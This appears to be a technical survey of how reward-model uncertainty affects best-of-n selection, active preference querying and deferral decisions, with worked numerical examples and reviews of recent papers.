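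The noise averages zero for every response, but the highest-scoring response probably has positive noise. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe this problem in business decisions, where choosing the option with the highest estimate leads to disappointment even when the estimates are unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example in which 30 options are all worth zero, yet the highest estimate is about two standard deviations too high.

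Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior distribution and rank the options by posterior mean, the expected quality given the score. In the example, the posterior mean is half the score. Halving every score corrects the forecast for the winner from 3.55 to 1.77 but doesn't change which response wins.

*Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies how to choose among treatments after an experiment, separates two errors that also apply here. The first is the gap between the winner's estimate and its true value, about 1.8 in the example. The second is the gap between that estimate and the value of the best option, about 1.0 here because the best of the 100 responses is worth 2.51. Halving the scores removes the first error, but the user still gets a response worth 1.77 when one worth 2.51 was available. Only a more accurate reward model could improve the choice.

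### When some scores are noisier than others

Now suppose that 50 of the 100 responses are clean, so their scores equal their true quality, and the other 50 have noise with a standard deviation of 3. The noisy scores have a variance of 1 + 9 = 10, so a noisy response's true quality is on average a tenth of its score. The highest noisy score is about 7.11, and the response with that score has an average true quality of 0.71. The best clean response has a score and true quality of 2.25.

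| Rule for choosing the winner | Forecast for the winner | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Highest raw score | 7.11 | 0.71 |
| Highest expected quality, given only the score | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Highest expected quality, given the score and its noise | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The rule in the second row is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish noisy responses from clean ones. Expected quality rises with the raw score to about 0.88 at a score of 1.65, then falls to about 0.39 at 3.6 because hardly any clean responses score that high. Beyond that, it rises slowly again. The rule therefore usually picks a response with a score near 1.65. Its forecast is accurate, but the third rule more than doubles the quality achieved because it is calibrated at the response level, shrinking each score by the right amount for that response.

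The noise estimates don't have to be exact. If the reward model reported a standard deviation of 1 for the noisy responses, their best score would shrink only to 3.56, and a noisy response would usually win. At a reported standard deviation of 1.47, the best noisy and clean responses have about the same score after shrinkage. The model could therefore understate the noise by nearly half and still usually make the right choice, provided it correctly identified which responses were noisy.

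### Calibration among the highest scores

If each score equals the expected quality of the responses that receive it, this remains true after best-of-n selects by that score. For a given prompt, a response's chance of winning depends only on how its score ranks, so best-of-n picks more high-scoring responses but doesn't favour better or worse ones among those with the same score. Winners with a score of 2 therefore have the same average quality as all responses with a score of 2.

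This argument requires calibration on each prompt, not just on average over prompts. In the earlier example of flattery, 10% of the responses that scored 0.8 were flattering. The flattering ones came from hard prompts, where the policy's responses rarely scored 0.8. Best-of-100 finds a response that scores 0.8 for nearly every easy prompt and for 87% of the hard ones. Flattering responses then make up 46% of the winners that score 0.8, and only 55% of all winners with that score are right.

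Ordinary calibration tests also barely cover the high scores that best-of-n selects. In best-of-1,000, about 63% of the winners come from the top 0.1% of the policy's scores, and 99% come from the top 0.5%. Even if the reward model were completely wrong about the top 0.1% of responses, this would add at most 0.001 to an ECE computed on individual responses, or about 0.002 to one computed on pairs, because those responses make up so little of the test data. A random test set of 10,000 responses would contain about ten of them.

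A more direct test is to run best-of-n on many prompts and ask people to judge the winners. A thousand prompts would give a thousand labels on the responses that best-of-n selects. Scoring the winners with a second reward model is a weaker test. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows a similar problem with policies that assign treatments to people. If analysts evaluate the chosen policy with a predictive model, the estimate is biased even when they choose the policy on one part of the data and evaluate it on another. A standard estimator that also uses observed outcomes avoids this bias.

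### Posterior means, lower bounds and ensemble minimums

Choosing the candidate with the highest posterior mean needs no extra penalty for uncertainty, however many candidates there are, but it assumes that the prior and the noise estimates are right. A developer who doesn't know the form of the reward model's systematic errors can't shrink the scores correctly.

A lower confidence bound instead subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from each score. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) give the reasoning in *From Curiosity to Caution*. If the bound holds for the chosen response, that response's true quality is at least its bound, which is at least as high as the best response's bound because selection picks the highest. The loss is therefore at most the gap between the best response's true quality and its bound. The bound must hold for the chosen response and be reasonably tight for the best one, but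 its accuracy for other responses doesn't matter.

Coverage for a typical response doesn't guarantee coverage for the winner. In the first example, the score minus 1.645 is a valid 95% lower bound for any response picked in advance. For the winner of best-of-100, this bound fails about 57% of the time. It averages 1.90, above the winner's average quality of 1.77.

The multiple, λ, may also have to grow with n. In the example with clean and noisy responses, subtracting λ times the noise's standard deviation from the raw scores makes the two groups about equally competitive at λ = 1.6 when n = 100 and at λ = 2.7 when n = 10,000. A developer who tuned λ with a small n and then drew many more responses would again pick noisy winners, whereas correct shrinkage works at both values of n.

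Taking the lowest score in an ensemble needs no λ, but the rule becomes more cautious as members are added. If the members' errors are independent and normally distributed, the minimum of five scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the distribution's mean, and the minimum of 20 is 1.87 below. The rule relies on at least one member giving an overrated response a low score, so it fails when all the members share an error. It nevertheless prevented overoptimization in Coste and colleagues' best-of-n experiments with noisy labels.

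### Bayesian reward models with Laplace-LoRA

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to get uncertainty from a single reward model in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. They trained the model with low-rank adapters (LoRA), then applied a Laplace approximation to the adapter weights, not just to a linear head. This keeps the original score as the mean and adds a variance. They then subtracted k times either the standard deviation or the variance from that mean.

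The set-up was close to that of Coste and colleagues, but the reward models had 70 million parameters. With the ordinary reward model, the gold score fell when n was large. Both penalties gave considerably better results, and the variance penalty was perhaps slightly better at low KL divergence. An ensemble of ordinary models clearly beat a single one, and adding Laplace uncertainty to the ensemble improved results further. The paper's conclusion extends the claim to RLHF, but its results section covers only best-of-n.

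Yang and colleagues averaged the ensemble members' scores and treated the members' errors as independent, so the combined variance is too small wherever the members share errors. Their formula also uses only each member's own variance estimate, so it leaves out disagreement between the members' scores.

Yang and colleagues compared several values of k by gold score but did not measure the calibration of the reward models' variances. The penalty grew as n rose, which they took as a promising sign that the method was producing the expected uncertainty. This growth shows that the selected responses had larger estimated variances, but not that the variances were largest where the scores were most inflated. The improvement in gold score is indirect evidence that the variances were at least partly right.

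### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

Yu and colleagues estimate uncertainty from how unfamiliar a response looks to the reward model. They adapt random network distillation, a technique that encourages agents to explore by rewarding them for reaching states that a small network predicts badly. Their method, caution, reverses the sign and penalizes bad predictions. It works as follows:

1. Freeze the reward model and record its internal features after the tenth layer for each response.
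2. Train a second network to predict these features on the policy's own responses to training prompts. This requires no labels.
3. For a new response, take the squared prediction error as the uncertainty.
4. Put the scores and the uncertainties on a common scale, combine them with a chosen weight, and select the response with the highest result.

They tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the policy and an OpenAssistant reward model. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, which contains grade-school math problems, but also applied it to the harder problems of MATH-500 and the varied reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The table shows the best accuracy at any n up to 512, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

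| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Lowest uncertainty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Both combined | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, combining the two raised accuracy at n = 512 by 9.6 percentage points. The paper reports a relative gain of 15.5%, comparing the combined method's peak accuracy with the reward model's accuracy at n = 512. It also describes accuracy as rising steadily with n, although the table shows a drop of 1.5 points from the peak.

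On the two harder datasets, selecting responses by prediction error alone, without the reward model's score, worked best. If prediction error measured only how far to trust a score, it should not identify correct answers without one. It must therefore also correlate with correctness, probably in part because it reflects the answer format. The prompt asked for the final number after a special marker, and typical responses used it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that on easier problems, where most responses contain the right answer, penalizing prediction error at least filters out responses that ignore the required format. Some of the gain may therefore come from selecting responses that an automatic grader could read.

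Ablations by Yu and colleagues also suggest that the relative sizes of prediction errors across responses matter more than their overall size. A more complex predictor reduced the average prediction error from about 0.24 to 0.13, but accuracy at n = 512 fell from 82.2% to 80.2%. They explain that the predictor became so good at predicting the features of unusual responses that its error no longer separated them from ordinary ones. Replacing the reward model's features with those of a random network reduced accuracy from 81.0% to 74.9% at the same penalty weight. They did not test whether prediction error tracks the size of the reward model's errors, so the study measures the quality of the selected answers but not calibration.

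They also analyse a simplified model in which each response is a list of normally distributed features. Some directions in this feature space are familiar from training and others are not. True quality depends only on the familiar directions. The reward model has the right weights for those but also gives arbitrary weights to the unfamiliar ones. If the familiar and unfamiliar parts are independent, best-of-n obtains this share of the best candidate's quality:

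1 / √(1 + ρ²),

where ρ is the standard deviation of the spurious part of the score divided by that of the true part. With ρ = 1 the share is 71%, as in the first example, where the winner is worth 1.77 and the best response 2.51.

A large enough penalty on the unfamiliar part turns the score into a valid lower bound, apart from a small approximation error. The expected loss then stays below a constant that doesn't depend on n. The best candidate's quality grows roughly as √(2 log n), so the share of it that is lost approaches zero as n increases, whereas without the penalty that share never shrinks.

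This analysis doesn't explain the declines in the experiments, because plain best-of-n in the model keeps improving as n grows and loses only a fixed share. It assumes that unfamiliar features never make a response better, which rules out the original good answers that a cautious rule is most likely to reject. It also penalizes the prediction error itself, whereas the experiments penalize its square, which is harsher on outliers.

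### Tuning how hard to select

A developer can also keep the scores as they are and limit the search. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, define the hacking threshold as the point beyond which stronger selection lowers true quality while the reward model's score keeps rising. They convert each score to its percentile u among the policy's responses. If r(u) is the average true quality at percentile u, best-of-n yields

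average of r(u), weighted by n × u^(n−1).

In one of their examples, r(u) is proportional to u¹² × (1 − u), scaled to a maximum of 1. True quality is highest at the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the top. By their formula, the expected quality is 0.19 for a single response, peaks at 0.68 for n = 12 or 13, and falls to 0.27 for n = 100 and 0.03 for n = 1,000.

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, uses a sample of responses with known true quality to find where the slope of this curve is zero. It also tunes soft best-of-n, which picks a response at random but favours high scores, and Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of candidates. If the scores are uniformly distributed, Best-of-Poisson has at most 0.007 more KL divergence than the best possible policy with the same average score. Khalaf and colleagues call the tuning a one-time calibration, but it uses measured true quality to choose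 a setting and doesn't calibrate any probability or variance.

They base the search on a theorem that the curve either moves in one direction or has a single turning point. The theorem requires that stronger selection always shift weight toward higher percentiles, and that the relative effect on each percentile increase with u. Best-of-n meets both conditions. The theorem also requires true quality to be bounded and non-negative, but these requirements are too weak. Suppose each response has an even chance of being clean or noisy, as in the second example. Choosing by raw score then gives an expected quality of about 0.60 at n = 7, 0.57 at n = 20 and 0.71 at n = 100. Capping extreme values and adding a constant would satisfy the theorem's requirements without removing the dip.

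The theorem would hold for best-of-n if true quality had a single peak as a function of the score's percentile. Otherwise, HedgeTune could stop at a minimum or the lower of two peaks. A developer can avoid this by calculating the whole curve from the same sample and choosing its highest point.

Khalaf and colleagues tested how errors confined to the highest scores affect selection. They generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and reversed the relation between score and true quality only among the top 5% to 20% of responses. With the top 5% reversed, about 92% of best-of-50 winners come from the affected group. From about n = 50, a tuned version of soft best-of-n did about 10% better than plain best-of-n, measured by the probability that the chosen summary's true reward beat a random summary's by at least 10%. They call this probability a "calibrated reward", but it is not calibration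 in the usual sense.

A second experiment used the data of Coste and colleagues, with 12,600 responses per prompt, and reward models of 44 million parameters trained on 10,000 to 80,000 pairs. Where overoptimization occurred, tuning n found the peak in quality, and a suitably tuned soft rule reached the same quality without declining at larger n. Where the reward model disagreed with the gold model throughout, it was best not to select at all. The gold model had already scored every response, whereas a developer relying on human labels would have far fewer scores at the top of the reward range, which determines the curve for large n.

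HedgeTune also chooses one setting for all prompts, so it has the same limitation as a global recalibration. If selection starts to do harm at n = 5 for poems and at n = 500 for factual questions, any single n is wrong for at least one of them. Within a prompt, HedgeTune cannot distinguish a reliable high score from an unreliable one. In the example with clean and noisy responses, the best n up to 100 yields about 0.71, while selection that accounts for each response's noise yields 2.25.

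## Which uncertainty should choose the next preference query?

More labels reduce epistemic uncertainty, but human labels are expensive. Gleave and Irving estimate that comparing 100,000 pairs of summaries, at five minutes each, takes about four years of full-time work. Zhou and Biyik (2026) point out in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* that each answer also carries at most one bit of information. Developers therefore try to ask only about the pairs the reward model will learn most from, an approach called active learning.

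In pool-based querying, the developer starts with a large pool of unlabelled pairs and a reward model trained on a few labelled ones. A rule scores every pair in the pool, and people label the pair or batch with the highest scores. The developer then retrains the reward model and rescores the remaining pairs. The usual test is whether the model reaches the same quality with fewer labels than it would need if the pairs were picked at random.

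### The main query rules

The smallest-margin rule picks the pair of responses, A and B, for which the predicted probability that A beats B is closest to 50%, and it needs only one reward model. The variance rule computes that probability with each member of an ensemble and picks the pair for which the results vary most. Thompson sampling picks one ensemble member at random, then the pair for which that member predicts the highest reward, so it concentrates labels on responses that at least one member rates highly.

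Expected information gain measures how much a label should reduce the uncertainty about which member is right. If the members predict probabilities p₁ to p_K, with an average of p̄, then

information gain = H(p̄) − average of H(p_k),

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H is the entropy in bits, which is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. H(p̄) is the total uncertainty about the label, the average of H(p_k) is the aleatoric part, and the difference is the epistemic part.

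Consider two pairs with the same averaged prediction:

| | Members agree | Members disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Members' predictions | All 50% | Half 90%, half 10% |
| Averaged prediction | 50% | 50% |
| Total entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average entropy of the members | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| Information gain | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |

If the members disagree and a person prefers A, the members that predicted 90% become nine times as credible as those that predicted 10%. If they all predicted 50%, no answer can favour one member over another. The smallest-margin rule cannot distinguish the two pairs because the averaged prediction is 50% for both, and better calibration of that average would not help. Suppose people are evenly split on each of 1,000 pairs where every member predicts 50%. On another 1,000 pairs, where the members disagree, suppose A has a 90% chance of winning on half of the pairs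 and a 10% chance on the other half. A wins about 50% of comparisons in both groups, so the averaged prediction is already perfectly calibrated in each.

Another family of rules comes from the statistical theory of experimental design. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply it to the reward model's final linear layer. Let x be the difference between the two responses' features and p the predicted probability that A wins. The Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely a set of comparisons determines the layer's weights, is

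M = sum over pairs of p(1 − p) x xᵀ.

A D-optimal design picks the batch that maximizes the determinant of M. Adding one pair multiplies the determinant by 1 + p(1 − p)v, where v = xᵀM⁻¹x is the estimated variance of that pair's margin. The best pairs therefore have an uncertain margin and an outcome that is hard to predict. Shen and colleagues compare a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

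When the members of an ensemble disagree only slightly, the other rules also reduce to p and v:

| Rule | Ranks pairs by | Margin variance a 90% pair needs to outrank a 50% pair |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest margin | p(1 − p) | Cannot outrank it |
| Ensemble variance | [p(1 − p)]² × v | More than 7.7 times as much |
| Information gain or D-optimal design | p(1 − p) × v | More than 2.8 times as much |
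| Widest interval for the margin | v | Any larger amount |

Dividing all margins by a global temperature T does not change the smallest-margin ranking, but it can change the variance and information-gain rankings. Suppose two ensemble members give one pair margins of 3 and 6, and another pair margins of −0.4 and 0.4. The information gains are 0.018 and 0.028 bits, so people label the second pair, which has the higher gain. With T = 2, the gains become 0.034 and 0.007 bits, so people label the first pair instead. Overconfidence in the ensemble can therefore keep people from labelling pairs on which its members favour the same response with different strength.

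The selection rule must also use the variance of the margin between two responses' scores, not the variance of each score. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) trains several reward heads on a frozen language model and chooses pairs using upper and lower bounds set by the standard deviation of each response's score. Each head's scores include an arbitrary constant, and differences in these constants can widen the bounds even when the heads agree on the margin.

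### Gleave and Irving's negative result

Gleave and Irving tested three of these rules (smallest margin, ensemble variance and Thompson sampling) on a reward model with 417 million parameters. The pool held 92,858 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. At each step they drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of the one the rule ranked highest, until they had 4,096 labels. They repeated this with five random seeds. None of the three rules was significantly better than random choice, on summaries of either Reddit posts or news articles.

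The predicted probabilities were well calibrated in aggregate, so poor calibration in the usual sense does not explain this. Gleave and Irving suspect that the smallest-margin rule chose pairs on which people disagreed. Aleatoric uncertainty varied greatly between pairs in these data and was often large enough to hide the epistemic uncertainty.

The variance rule should avoid that problem, so they considered three other explanations: the variance was a poor estimate, the rule used it badly, or all the pairs were about equally informative. Their test with synthetic labels, described earlier, suggests that the variance was a poor estimate. Its rank correlation with error rose from 0.25 with three ensemble members to only 0.36 with 42, and a correlation of 0.36 accounts for about 13% of the variation.

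A correlation of 0.36 still helps somewhat. If variance and error were roughly normally distributed, the pair with the highest variance out of 16 would have an error about 0.6 standard deviations above average. But a single label can't always correct a large error, and the task left little room for improvement. A reward model of the same size trained on the full dataset agreed with the human labels only about 62% of the time. Gleave and Irving add that choosing pairs at random may work unusually well on a task as narrow as summarization, and that generating new pairs might help more than choosing among existing ones.

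Active learning has worked better in simulated control. Gleave and Irving cite earlier work in which ensemble variance helped on about three quarters of robotics and Atari tasks. Zhou and Biyik replace the ensemble with a Kalman filter, which updates a bell-shaped distribution over the model's weights after each answer. They restrict the weights to a small subspace to keep this manageable, and then draw as many reward models from it as they need to estimate information gain. Their method matched or beat four alternatives in label efficiency and calibration. But these tasks do not involve a shared pretrained language model, which is the suspected weakness of Gleave and Irving's ensemble.

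### Avoiding redundant questions

*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) offers another explanation for the failure. Real labelling projects send out questions in batches, and the pairs with the highest information gain may all cover the same thing. The Reddit pool contains about 14,000 distinct prompts, so most prompts appear in several pairs. When Melo and colleagues chose batches of 320 by information gain alone, only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct, and the reward model learned no faster than with random choice.

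Their method, BAL-PM, ranks pairs by

information gain + β × novelty of the prompt,

where β here sets the weight of novelty and is unrelated to the KL coefficient. Novelty is high for a prompt in a sparsely covered part of the language model's feature space, and it falls whenever the batch takes a similar prompt. An ensemble of small networks on a frozen 7-billion-parameter model supplies the information gain. BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random choice on Reddit summaries and 68% fewer on news summaries, which were not in the pool. The saving on Reddit was about the same with frozen models of 70 and 140 billion parameters.

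Performance fell when Melo and colleagues removed either term, and also when they replaced information gain with total entropy. The improvement therefore came partly from diversity, which requires no uncertainty estimate, and partly from ranking pairs by epistemic uncertainty. The information gains did not need to have the right absolute size, because Melo and colleagues tuned β on held-out labels.

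They measured success by the average log-likelihood of test labels, which rewards accurate probabilities as well as correct verdicts, so the 33% saving may not be the same when measured by accuracy. They left policy training to future work. Redundancy is also a weaker explanation for Gleave and Irving's result, because choosing the best of 16 random pairs leaves fewer chances to pick near-duplicates.

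### What the Fisher information adds

Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules using responses from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round they sampled 500 prompts with ten responses each, giving 22,500 possible pairs, and a gold reward model labelled 125 to 1,000 of them. They then tested how well the new reward model ranked 500 responses to each test prompt and how good its top choice was. Two D-optimal designs, one of which also counts the information in earlier batches, did best and were the most stable across five seeds. The paper presents these results as curves and gives no overall percentage of labels saved.

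A D-optimal design favors diverse pairs without a separate novelty term. Suppose a pair has p = 50% and a margin variance of 4. Adding it doubles the determinant, since 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 2, and halves its margin variance to 2. Adding an identical pair next would multiply the determinant by only 1.5.

One competing rule maximizes the same determinant without the factor p(1 − p), so it doesn't use the reward model's predictions. It did worse, which suggests that the predictions add something beyond diversity. They may not need to be very accurate, because p(1 − p) changes slowly near 50%, falling only from 0.25 at 50% to 0.21 at 70%. Overconfidence matters more at the extremes. If the predicted probability is 90% when it should be 80%, the factor is 0.09 instead of 0.16, and the pair is rated a little over half as informative as it should be. The experiment did not vary calibration separately,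 so it cannot show how much of the gain depends on it. The gold model's labels also contained no real disagreement between people, which Gleave and Irving blame for the smallest-margin rule's poor choices.

### Near-ties and noisy labels

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that near-ties are the most informative pairs. Their goal is to predict the preferred response correctly for every pair in the pool. A pair with a margin of 2.0 ± 1.5 is very uncertain, but its whole interval is above zero, so the winner is already clear. A pair with a margin of 0.2 ± 0.5 has a narrower interval that includes zero. Their rule picks the pair with the largest value of

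width of the interval on each side − absolute margin,

which is −0.5 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second.

Zhao and Jun prove that their rule can save many labels. For example, suppose that 99 of 100 unrelated pairs have a true margin of 1 and the other has a margin of 0.1. A rule that always picks the widest interval keeps returning to all 100 pairs until it has settled the hardest one. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it needs about 100/0.1² = 10,000 labels, while Zhao and Jun's rule needs about 100 + 1/0.1² = 200.

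The apparent conflict with Gleave and Irving's concern that pairs near 50% produce noisy labels arises because a predicted margin near zero can mean two things: the model is uncertain which response people prefer, or it confidently predicts an even split. Zhao and Jun's rule separates these cases by the width of the interval. In the earlier example, where all members predict 50%, the interval has no width and the value is zero. The smallest-margin rule ignores width, so it can keep selecting a pair on which people are evenly split, even though more labels won't change the split.

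The value of a noisy label also depends on the source of the noise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, labels are noisiest at a margin of zero, but the sigmoid is also steepest there, so each label provides the most information about the margin. Careless labelling only reduces that information. If annotators flip 25% of their answers at random, a label on a near-tie provides only a quarter as much as it would without the flips. *ActiveDPO* (2025) likewise predicts that different query rules will perform similarly on very noisy datasets.

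Resolving near-ties is also worthwhile only for some goals. If people prefer response A 55% of the time, it takes roughly 380 independent labels to establish that preference at the 95% level, compared with about 12 if they prefer it 75% of the time. But choosing the wrong response in the 55% case loses only 0.2 points of score. A developer who wants every ranking to be right should collect those labels, while one who wants best-of-n to select good responses may have better uses for them.

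Zhao and Jun tested their rule on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, training a linear head on features from a frozen language model. Over 50 runs, their rule was consistently more accurate than five alternatives. D-optimal design did well early and then improved slowly, while the smallest-margin rule started slowly and caught up. Zhao and Jun attribute the slowdown to D-optimal design ignoring the labels, though their formula for D-optimal design uses probabilities estimated from those labels. Their reward model also chose better responses in best-of-8, as scored by two larger reward models, but the advantage over D-optimal design was smaller and some confidence intervals included zero.

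The smallest-margin rule, which omits the width term, did much worse than random choice in a synthetic test with 60 easy pairs and 40 near-ties that all depended on the same unfamiliar feature. It used its labels on the near-ties, which gave little information about the other features and left many easy pairs with wide intervals. The test measured the share of pairs whose intervals excluded zero, which is close to what Zhao and Jun's own rule optimizes. The gains from their rule depend on margins and widths being on compatible scales. If the intervals were half as wide as they should be, the pair at 0.2 ± 0.5 would become 0.2 ± 0.25, and its value would fall from 0.3 to 0.05.

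Some rules instead query the largest margins. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested one in online DPO, where the policy generates new responses throughout training and a judge model labels them. The rule picks the prompts where the policy's responses vary most, then the pairs with the largest margins. With policies of up to 7 billion parameters and several judges, it did not consistently improve win rate over random choice, and it made each cycle about 20 times slower.

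The active rule did sometimes prevent a collapse in benchmark accuracy. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B for harmlessness with a safety-specific judge, random choice lowered average accuracy by 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9 across seeds, while the active rule raised it by 0.1 points, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The negative result on win rates is weak evidence about information gain, because this rule doesn't measure disagreement within an ensemble and favours the lopsided pairs to which the Fisher information gives little weight. But the result does show that random choice is hard to beat when the policy keeps generating new responses.

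### Labelling confident pairs with the model's own prediction

A developer can also keep the confident pairs and let the model label them. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, do this in ADPO, a version of DPO. In DPO, the score of a response is a multiple of the log ratio between its current probability and its probability under the reference policy. If the absolute margin is below a threshold, ADPO asks for a human label. Otherwise it trains on the response that the model already favours. (The published formula has the inequality reversed, but the text and the label counts match this version.)

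The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a dataset of about 62,000 pairs and tested on six benchmarks. These included GSM8K and TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

| Training | Human labels | Average of six benchmarks | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0 | 57.3 | 40.4 | 27.9 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.6 | 41.4 | 30.2 |
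| DPO, all pairs | 62,000 | 58.7 | 41.9 | 29.7 |
| ADPO, threshold 1.0 | 16,000 | 58.1 | 48.4 | 20.4 |
| ADPO, threshold 1.3 | 24,000 | 58.6 | 47.6 | 24.4 |
| ADPO, threshold 1.5 | 32,000 | 59.0 | 45.5 | 28.5 |
| ADPO, threshold 1.8 | 43,000 | 58.8 | 43.2 | 29.3 |

With a threshold of 1.5, ADPO used about half as many labels as DPO and had a slightly higher average. But DPO had almost reached its final average after 35,700 labels, without choosing its queries. ADPO's lead comes entirely from TruthfulQA. On the other five benchmarks, it averages 61.7, against 62.0 for DPO. When Ji and colleagues discarded the pairs the model was confident about instead of letting it label them, the average was at most 58.5, even with 43,000 human labels. So the gain came from the model's own labels, not from choosing better questions for people.

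Self-labelling relies on calibration more directly than the other methods, because the threshold determines which of the model's predictions become training data. A margin of 1.5 means a predicted 82% chance that the favoured response wins. If that figure is right and reflects disagreement among people, the self-assigned label is better than a human one, because it always matches the majority, while a random person would differ 18% of the time. If the 18% instead reflects the model's uncertainty about which response most people prefer, the label contradicts the majority in 18% of such cases.

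Overconfidence raises this error rate. If every margin is 1.6 times as large as it should be, the favoured response at a margin of 1.5 has a 72% chance of winning, and up to 28% of the self-assigned labels at the threshold are wrong. Raising the threshold to 2.4 would correct this. But no single threshold works if only the margins on poems are inflated, to double what they should be. At a threshold of 1.5, a pair of poems can then be labelled without anyone checking it when the favoured poem has only a 68% chance of winning.

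Training then strengthens the mistake. If people preferred the favoured response less often than the model predicts, their labels would lower the margin. A self-assigned label always agrees with the model, so it raises the margin further and makes similar pairs more likely to cross the threshold. The results for low thresholds are consistent with this. At a threshold of 1.0, the model labelled about three quarters of the pairs itself, and its GSM8K score ended 7.5 points below where it started. However, Ji and colleagues also saw unstable training on GSM8K, and the TruthfulQA score improved in the same run, so errors in the self-assigned labels may not be the only cause of the drop.

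Recalibrating on the new human labels would not reveal the problem, because all of those labels come from pairs with small margins. The developer would also need people to label a random sample of the pairs with large margins.

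## When can a reward model's confidence decide whether to abstain or defer?

When a reward model has low confidence about which of two responses is better, the system using it can leave the comparison undecided (abstain) or send it to a person or a stronger judge (defer). Both options have drawbacks, so the developer needs a rule for when the reward model's verdict is good enough to accept.

### The cost rule

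Suppose a wrong verdict costs 10 units and asking a person, who is always right, costs 1. Accepting a verdict with a 20% chance of error costs 2 on average, so it is cheaper to ask. Accepting one with a 5% chance of error costs only 0.5. The two options cost the same at 10%, so the system should accept verdicts with at least 90% confidence and defer the rest. In general,

confidence threshold = 1 − (cost of asking / cost of an error).

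*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces rules of this kind to a 1970 paper by Chow on the trade-off between errors and rejections. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives an equivalent form, in which a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and abstaining scores 0. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining when confidence exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is again 90% for λ = 9.

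The rule works only if the stated confidence is accurate. If comparisons stated at 90% are right only 75% of the time, accepting one incurs an average loss of 2.5 instead of 1. Underconfidence also increases the loss. If verdicts stated at 85% are right 97% of the time, deferring one incurs a loss of 1, while accepting it would incur an average loss of only 0.3.

The chance of error also depends on what counts as an error. The sigmoid of the margin is the relevant probability if a verdict must match one randomly chosen person, but it can understate the chance that the verdict matches the majority.

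A stronger judge makes mistakes as well. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive the best rule for this case, which is to defer when

chance that the judge is right − chance that the first model is right > cost of asking / cost of an error.

If a wrong verdict carries a loss of 10 and deferring carries a loss of 1, deferring is justified only when the judge is at least 10 percentage points more accurate than the reward model on that comparison. If the reward model is right 75% of the time and the judge 80%, the expected loss is 2.5 for accepting the reward model's verdict and 1 + 2 = 3 for deferring. The system should therefore accept the verdict, even though the simple rule would defer it.

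The reward model's confidence is enough to decide when to defer to a judge if the judge is equally accurate on every comparison. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that confidence can fail when the judge is good at only some kinds of question, when the labels are noisy, or when the data have changed since training. For example, if people are evenly split on a pair, the reward model and the judge each agree with a randomly chosen person half the time, so deferring gains nothing.

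### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of comparisons on which the system accepts the reward model's prediction. Selective risk is the share of accepted predictions that are wrong. Lowering the confidence threshold raises coverage and usually raises selective risk. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage across all thresholds.

The table below gives the curve for the overconfident reward model described at the start, with 1,000 comparisons in three bins. The last column uses costs of 10 and 1.

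| Verdicts accepted | Coverage | Risk implied by stated confidence | Selective risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | none | none | 1,000 |
| Highest bin | 25% | 7% | 19% | 1,225 |
| Two highest bins | 60% | 18% | 27% | 1,995 |
| All | 100% | 27% | 34% | 3,355 |

A developer who takes the stated probabilities at face value and requires 90% confidence accepts the reward model's judgments in the highest bin, where the average prediction is 93%. The total loss is then 1,225 units, compared with 1,000 for deferring every comparison. Temperature scaling with T = 1.6 lowers that bin's confidence to 83%, so the system defers all 1,000 comparisons. Recalibration therefore reduces the loss by 225 units, but only because the system no longer uses the reward model.

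To lower the total cost, the reward model's confidence has to rank its errors below its correct judgments more reliably. Suppose the highest bin contains 150 factual questions, with 97% judged correctly, and 100 requests for poems, with 57% judged correctly. If the model's confidence separated the two groups, the system could accept only the factual questions, at a total cost of 45 + 850 = 895. How well confidence ranks errors determines the shape of the curve, and calibration determines where on the curve a stated threshold falls.

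*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real curves with the curve from a perfect ordering, in which every right verdict has higher confidence than every wrong one. With that ordering, the reward model in the table could cover 66% of comparisons without a mistake. Temperature scaling cannot narrow the gap between the real and perfect curves when each comparison has two options, because it never changes how the comparisons rank by confidence. It can change the ranking slightly when there are three or more options.

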